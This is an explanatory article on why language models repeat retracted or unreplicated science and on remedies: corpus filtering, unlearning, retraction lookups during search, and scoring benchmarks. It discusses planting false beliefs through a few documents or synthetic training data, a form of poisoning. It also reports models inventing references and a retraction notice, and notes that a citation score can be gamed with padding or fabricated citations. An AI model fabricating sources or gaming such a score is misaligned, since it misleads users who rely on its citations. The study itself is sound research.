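The "bixonimania" case seems to show that a false claim needs very little repetition before chatbots present it as true. Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented this eye condition to see whether chatbots would pick it up. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* gives sore, itchy eyes after a long time at a screen as an example of a complaint that could lead to the diagnosis. According to Smithsonian Magazine, which draws on Chris Stokel-Walker's 2026 report in *Nature*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints about the condition in early 2024. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the text of the preprints admitted that the research was made up. Several popular chatbots still presented the condition as real.

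Four documents is far fewer than the 2,000 or more that Slocum and colleagues needed. It is also fewer than the 12 in Dolma that explain "AVSS", an abbreviation for a patient with no fever and stable vital signs. Of the models that Jia and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got that abbreviation right. So the chatbots probably didn't all learn about bixonimania from four documents during training. Some may have found the preprints through web search, which needs only one good match. Other websites may also have copied the text, putting many more than four versions in the training corpora. Testing models with known training data, without web access, would distinguish these possibilities.

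Even if the chatbots did learn about bixonimania in training, the case doesn't show that four false documents can outweigh thousands of accurate ones, or that four good refutations could outweigh the literature on ego depletion. Before the press coverage, probably no separate literature disputed bixonimania, and the only warnings were the jokes and admissions in the preprints themselves. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that such warnings may do little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim. A model may need only a few mentions to learn a claim that no other source disputes, and the same could apply to claims from an obscure retracted paper that nobody has written about since.

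Because of the press coverage, most pages that mention bixonimania now call it a hoax, which makes it a useful test for future models. If frequency explains what models say, they should recognise the hoax when asked about the word. It is less clear what they will say to someone who only describes itchy eyes, since few articles about the hoax are written as medical advice.

### Corrections that stay separate from the claim

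A corpus can contain many refutations that have little effect on a model's advice, and one reason may be that the refutations are too similar. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were all paraphrases of a single description. The variety of documents made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly. But on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, models trained on more varied documents applied it much more.

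True corrections might work the same way. Databases copy retraction notices nearly word for word, and most reports of failed replications describe the same few experiments. A model trained on them could recognise the failure when asked and still give the old advice. Advice columns, lesson plans and self-help articles that took the failure into account would probably have more effect, but people write few of those. This is a guess, because the experiment tested false claims and not corrections. Researchers could check it by training one model on copied notices and another on the same number of varied documents.

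A count of passages would be the same whether a refutation appeared in 500 copies of one notice or in 500 different articles.

### When a model has the information but doesn't use it

A model can also give a false answer even when it has learned information that contradicts it. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Richter and colleagues found similar evidence in ordinary chatbots, which corrected far more neuromyths when told to look for unsupported assumptions.

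Li and colleagues looked for this kind of information inside the model. A language model's attention heads pass information between tokens, and each head outputs a list of numbers. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with a true or false answer, and trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best classifier was 83% accurate, while the model itself answered only about a third of the questions truthfully.

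That gap may overstate how much correct information the model contains. Recognising a true answer is easier than producing one, and the classifiers could have relied partly on clues in the wording, like those TurnTrout found in the benchmark's multiple-choice options.

To see whether the information could change the model's answers, Li and colleagues used a method they call inference-time intervention. For each head, they found the direction from its average output for false answers to its average output for true ones. They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers and, each time the model produced a token, shifted those heads' outputs:

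new output = old output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the direction towards true answers, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the shift (15 in the main setting for LLaMA-7B). The method doesn't change the training text or add facts about any particular study. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it raised the share of true answers from 33% to 67%. Stronger shifts made models reply "I have no comment" more often.

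On the 19 psychology questions, the shift turned seven false answers into true ones and no true answers into false ones, which raised the total from 4 to 11. Only five of the questions are about failed or retracted studies:

| Study | Before the shift | After the shift | Counted as true after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Willpower is limited | The experiments establish no law | Yes |
| Power posing | Expansive people are more likely to succeed | The experiments establish no principle | Yes |
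| Elderly priming | "The priming effect" | "The law" | Yes |
| Wakefield on MMR and autism | The paper confirmed a link | The paper did not link them | Yes |
| Daryl Bem on sensing the future | People can predict the future | The study established precognition | No |

Two of these are clear improvements. "The law" doesn't answer the question, and the new answer about Wakefield is misleading at best, because his paper is notorious for suggesting the link.

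Even the two good answers don't show that the model had stored the failed replications, since neither mentions them. The shift may have made the model more willing to reject the premise of a question. It also rejected premises on other subjects. For example, when asked which films were still illegal, it replied that the Dutch government doesn't ban films. This tendency could explain the two good answers, but it can't be the shift's only effect, because scores on three ordinary knowledge tests also improved slightly.

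To help settle this, researchers could ask the shifted model a control question about what principle the Stroop effect demonstrates, using the same wording as the question on power posing. In the Stroop effect, which has replicated many times, people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. If the model's answer were also that the experiments establish no principle, its answer on power posing would be weak evidence of what it had learned from the replications.

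## What removes or corrects these errors?

The best-supported remedy for retracted papers is to check each paper's status while a tool prepares its answer. Filtering the training corpus takes few resources, but nobody has shown how much it changes model outputs. Attempts to remove a claim from a trained model have mostly either left reworded versions of it intact or damaged other knowledge. Failed replications are harder to handle at every stage, because a finding can hold up in some forms but not others.

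### Removing or labelling papers in the corpus

Before training, developers can check the papers in a corpus against a list of retractions, then remove or label the matches. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of journal articles, acquired one such list, the Retraction Watch database, in September 2023 (Hauschke and Nazarovets, 2025), and anyone can now download it for free.

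Gracia searched peS2o, the collection of scientific papers inside the Dolma corpus, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. He estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. The share was 48% in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing else in peS2o mentioned the retraction, though Dolma's web pages and encyclopedias may mention some of them. One AI model did all the reading for the study. The first check of the rule used to match papers failed, but 145 of 150 matches in a larger check were correct.

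Removing these papers from training data might not change a model's answers much. In a related test, Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts that included thousands of uncorrected errors in EU law with the model it was built from. If the legal model had learned the errors, it should have preferred the erroneous wording more often, but it did so in 53.0% of pairs, against 54.6% for the original model. Many of the corrections changed only a few words, so a whole retracted paper could have a larger effect. Still, a paper's presence in a corpus doesn't show that it influenced any answer.

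Removing a paper also leaves everything others wrote about it. Tesseract Academy counts 1,171 citations of Wakefield's MMR article made after its retraction. Many of those probably criticise it, but most citations of a less notorious paper would repeat its result. Blogs and health sites would also remain, and Jia and colleagues found that these supply most of the support for disputed medical claims.

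Lists of retracted papers differ in what they include. According to Tesseract Academy, 137,243 DOIs are marked as retracted in at least one of four registers, but only 26,407 of them (19%) are marked in all four. Enago, a company that sells editing services, describes an earlier comparison of four sources in which Jodi Schneider and colleagues found even less overlap, with only 3% of 49,924 publications flagged by all four. Some of these differences are harmless, since a medical index has no reason to list a retracted engineering paper.

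A filter that removes retracted papers could be counterproductive if it relies on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. By Tesseract Academy's count, OpenAlex marks 94.5% of retraction notices as if they were retracted research. Crossref does this for under 1% of the same notices. A developer who cleaned a corpus with OpenAlex's flag would delete the retracted papers and most of the notices that explain why they are unreliable.

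Labelling keeps the paper in the corpus and adds a warning. This works well in a prompt, where four of the five models Gracia tested almost always chose a corrected legal passage once he had labelled it. He didn't test labels in training data, where Slocum and colleagues found that warnings did little to stop a model from accepting plausible claims. It is probably better to remove the paper from the training text and keep its status in a separate database for use during search.

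### Why failed replications are harder to label

A retraction applies to a single paper, which has a DOI, while a replication tests a claim that may appear in hundreds of papers. Marking the 1998 ego depletion article as "failed to replicate" would not flag the later articles that restate the theory in their introductions. Marking all of them would unfairly cast doubt on the other findings some of them report.

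The label would also need to specify which claim failed. For ego depletion, it would have to distinguish a few minutes of effort from half an hour or more, and for power posing, effects on hormones from effects on feelings. Someone would have to update each label as new studies came out, and the original researchers could reasonably object to many of the labels.

Chauhan proposes machine-readable databases of null results. Each record would give the hypothesis, the protocol, the outcome, the effect size with its confidence interval, and a link to the preregistration. These details are more useful than a single label because they would show a model, for example, that the 2016 and 2025 ego depletion projects used different tasks. FORRT's replication database already provides some of this information, though its entry on theory of mind in language models shows that the label "failed" can mislead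 when it appears without details.

Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to require a "training corpus card" for research that AI systems help to produce. The card would list the system's sources, say whether its developers removed retracted papers, and report null-result coverage:

coverage = claims recorded as null, failed or contradicted / all empirical claims recorded

The example card in the proposal has a coverage of 8%. Calculating coverage for a real corpus would be a large project because it would mean extracting and classifying every empirical claim in it. Low coverage would also be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other claims should fail.

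### Making a trained model forget

Many papers are retracted only after a model has learned from them. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers have tried unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is the main test of this on retracted science, and introduces a benchmark called SciUnlearn.

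Its retraction part covers 141 claims from 91 papers in Dolma that journals later retracted. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a reason explains an assertion. Paul and colleagues split the questions into two differently worded sets, trained a model to forget the answers in one set, and tested it on both. A model that had lost the claim should do badly on both sets, while one that had only learned to avoid certain answers should still do well on the set not used in training.

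They used two small open models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3 8B. One method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights in two directions at once:

new weights = old weights − η × (w₁ × gradient of loss on knowledge to keep − w₂ × gradient of loss on answers to forget)

The first term lowers the loss on the knowledge to keep, as ordinary training does, and the second raises the loss on the unwanted answers. The step size is η, and w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two terms.

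Another method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises an unwanted answer according to how likely it still is compared with the original model:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(β × log(p₀/p))

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the answer, p is the current one, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The penalty fades as p drops below p₀. The version in the table also trains on knowledge to keep. The first three columns give the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one, before and after training on the first set:

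| | Trained questions | Reworded questions | Claims from cited papers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo, before | 88% | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45% | 78% | 86% | 59% |
| OLMo, NPO | 63% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama, before | 85% | 76% | 84% | 65% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68% | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Llama, NPO | 33% | 13% | 66% | 51% |

Gradient difference mostly taught OLMo to give wrong answers to the questions it had trained on. The forgetting carried over to new wordings only with NPO in Llama, where it came with serious damage. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, fell from 65% to 51%. Guessing scores 25%, so Llama lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

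Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular wordings without removing the claim. That fits most of their results, but when they trained OLMo on the second set instead, gradient difference also substantially reduced exact matches on the first set, from 88% to 55%. Accuracy on claims from papers that the retracted ones cited fell too, from 87% to 68%. The settings listed for that run give less weight to preserving other knowledge, which could explain both drops.

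Llama's score of 13% is too low to be explained by forgetting alone. Guessing would get roughly a third of these questions right if the formats were evenly mixed, and the model still answered most questions about other material correctly. After NPO training on the second set, it matched only 2% of that set's answers. This is probably because NPO keeps making an answer less likely even after the model has been reduced to guessing. With the β of 0.3 that Paul and colleagues used, the pressure on an answer falls to a fifth of its initial strength only when the answer is about 1,500 times less likely than before. If the unwanted answer to a true-or-false question is "True", the model ends up answering "False". For a retracted claim, that can be a new error, because a retraction doesn't show that the claim is false.

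Paul and colleagues used OLMo to screen the questions and dropped claims it couldn't answer consistently, so its high starting scores don't show how well it recalls retracted papers. To check that OLMo had learned the claims in training, they compared its loss on benchmark questions (0.24 on average) with its loss on questions from 2025 papers (3.88). Part of that gap may come from the screening, since a model has a low loss on answers it gets right, and they don't report screening the 2025 questions the same way.

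Even successful unlearning would give most users the wrong result. Someone who pastes in a retracted paper needs to know about the retraction, and a model that has unlearned the paper's claim is no better able to mention it. Unlearning ego depletion would also remove knowledge a model needs to explain why long tasks differ from short ones. The 141 claims are few compared with more than 68,000 retractions, and nobody knows how much damage would build up if developers repeated unlearning for every new batch.

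### Looking up a paper's status during search

A search tool can check each paper for a retraction when it finds it, without any change to the model's weights. It looks up the paper's DOI in a retraction database and, if there is a match, either excludes the paper or passes the retraction notice to the model along with the text. Tay recommends that ordinary software then add "retracted" to the citation in the finished answer, so that the warning appears even if the model leaves it out. This would have kept the label that appeared in scite's search results but not in its written answer.

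The same check could cover uploaded files. The tool would read the DOI from the PDF, look it up and warn the user, even if the PDF has no retraction stamp. It wouldn't work for a scanned page or for a passage pasted in without its title.

Some tools exclude retracted papers, while others flag them. Tay found that Scopus AI excluded a well-known retracted paper, and he describes Web of Science's research assistant as taking the same approach. He suspects that some other tools rank retracted papers very low, because SciSpace showed him a quietly retracted paper only after he filtered the results by year and journal, and scite's assistant used it only when he forced it to. His suspicion is based on that one paper, which could also have ranked low because it matched his question poorly.

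Leaving retracted papers out of answers protects someone who wants a quick overview, but it does little for someone who has already read a retracted paper and wants to know whether to trust it, because the omission isn't explained. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, and that general chatbots should flag them, since people also ask about retracted work for historical reasons. A sensible default for both would be to leave retracted papers out of overviews and report the retraction whenever the user names the paper.

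Neither approach catches indirect reliance on retracted work. A review article that pooled ten trials, two of them later retracted, will pass the lookup if the review's own journal has taken no action on it. To catch this, the tool would have to check the review's references and work out whether its conclusion still holds without those two trials.

### What the makers of research tools have changed

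The clearest evidence of improvement comes from the search engine Consensus. Its cofounder Christian Salem told MIT Technology Review that "until recently, we didn't have great retraction data in our search engine". After the company combined data from publishers, data aggregators, its own web crawling and Retraction Watch, the tool cited five of the 21 retracted papers in the magazine's test, down from 18.

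The magazine ran that test independently of the company, but the test covered only one topic, and nearly a quarter of the papers still appeared in the answers. We can't tell from the nine-tool trial by Labenbacher and colleagues whether the improvement holds more widely. Consensus didn't get any complete set of answers right in that trial, but the researchers used its July 2025 version, which may predate some or all of the new data.

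Other makers had done less by the time of the magazine's 2025 report. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex flagged and was still collecting other sources. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes ScholarQA, said its tool didn't automatically detect or remove retracted papers. Perplexity said only that it doesn't claim to be fully accurate. These statements are more than a year old, so they may not describe the current products.

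Older search services already check routinely whether a paper has been retracted. Clarivate says that Web of Science flags retracted papers in its search results and shows the reasons recorded by Retraction Watch, and EBSCO describes similar flags in its own databases. Readers can also add a check themselves with a browser extension. MSK Library found that one such extension, LibKey Nomad, put a retraction warning in PubMed's list of results.

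### Asking for replication evidence

Checking for retractions won't catch a failed replication, so a user may have to ask a useful question such as "Have other researchers repeated this finding, how large were their studies, and what did they find?" The most similar prompt with measured results is Richter and colleagues' instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, which cut errors on neuromyth requests by more than half. That instruction relied on information already in the models' training data, which probably covers ego depletion and power posing too.

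The same prompt is riskier for an obscure finding. If the replication wasn't in its training data, a model without web search can only guess, and the prompt may lead it to make one up, much as Thelwall's prompt led one model to invent a retraction notice. Turning on web search and opening the cited replication guards against this.

The question should also leave both answers open. "Why did this finding fail to replicate?" assumes a failure, just as "How does chelation treat cancer?" assumes that it works. A model that accepts one of these assumptions may well accept the other.

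### Scoring tools on retracted papers

Benchmarks could give developers a reason to add these checks. Chauhan's retraction-aware score is one minus the share of supporting citations that point to retracted papers without a warning. If an answer cites 50 papers in support of its claims and two of them are retracted and unflagged, the score is

1 − 2/50 = 0.96

That figure may be less impressive than it looks, because a tool that never checks may average 0.998 on ordinary questions, where perfect checking could add only 0.002.

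A tool can also easily raise its score without removing retracted papers. Only citations that support a claim count, so adding irrelevant references doesn't help, but 50 more relevant ones would raise 0.96 to 0.98 with both retracted papers still cited. An answer with no citations scores a perfect 1, as does one with only invented references, because a paper that doesn't exist can't have been retracted. DeepSeek would therefore score very well, even though it made up most of its references in the stem-cell audit.

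A second figure, the percentage of retracted papers in the answers that carry a warning, would fix the dilution. In the example, it would be 0% no matter how many sound papers the tool added. Neither figure measures how a tool handles failed replications, so an answer that cites ten unretracted papers on elderly priming as proof that the effect is real still scores 1.

### When a correction goes too far

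Each of these remedies can also suppress sound research. A corpus filter that matches papers by title may delete the wrong version, and about 3% of Gracia's matches were another publication of the same work. In SciUnlearn, NPO training on the first question set cut Llama's accuracy from 84% to 66% on claims from papers that the retracted ones had cited.

Prompts that ask a model to find errors in a paper may carry the largest risk. The three models Thelwall tested almost never said that a sound paper had been retracted, but they reported "clear errors" in most of the sound papers, even though his prompt told them to leave out errors they were unsure about. Some of the reported errors were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" in place of "decreasing". Asking a question with a definite answer on record, such as whether a paper has been retracted, seems much safer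 than an open-ended request to find errors.

How much overcorrection costs depends on how many of the findings are sound. Suppose a model accepts every finding it meets, and a sceptical prompt makes it reject 90% of the failed ones but also 40% of the sound ones:

| Findings | Errors without the prompt | Errors with the prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 sound, 50 failed | 50 | 25 |
| 90 sound, 10 failed | 10 | 37 |

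The prompt halves the errors in the first group and nearly quadruples them in the second. The first group resembles the replication record of the social and behavioural sciences. The second might be a list of well-tested medical treatments, where wrongly dismissing a finding could lead someone to stop taking a drug that works.

A model can avoid some of these errors by admitting that it doesn't know, but models seldom do so without being asked to. When Gracia asked five models about corrected passages of EU law without giving them the documents, they admitted not knowing in only one of 295 answers, though his short prompt pushed them to answer. He suggests training models to admit when they don't know. For a finding with one small positive study and no replication, "nobody has tested this properly" is more accurate than endorsing it or calling it debunked.
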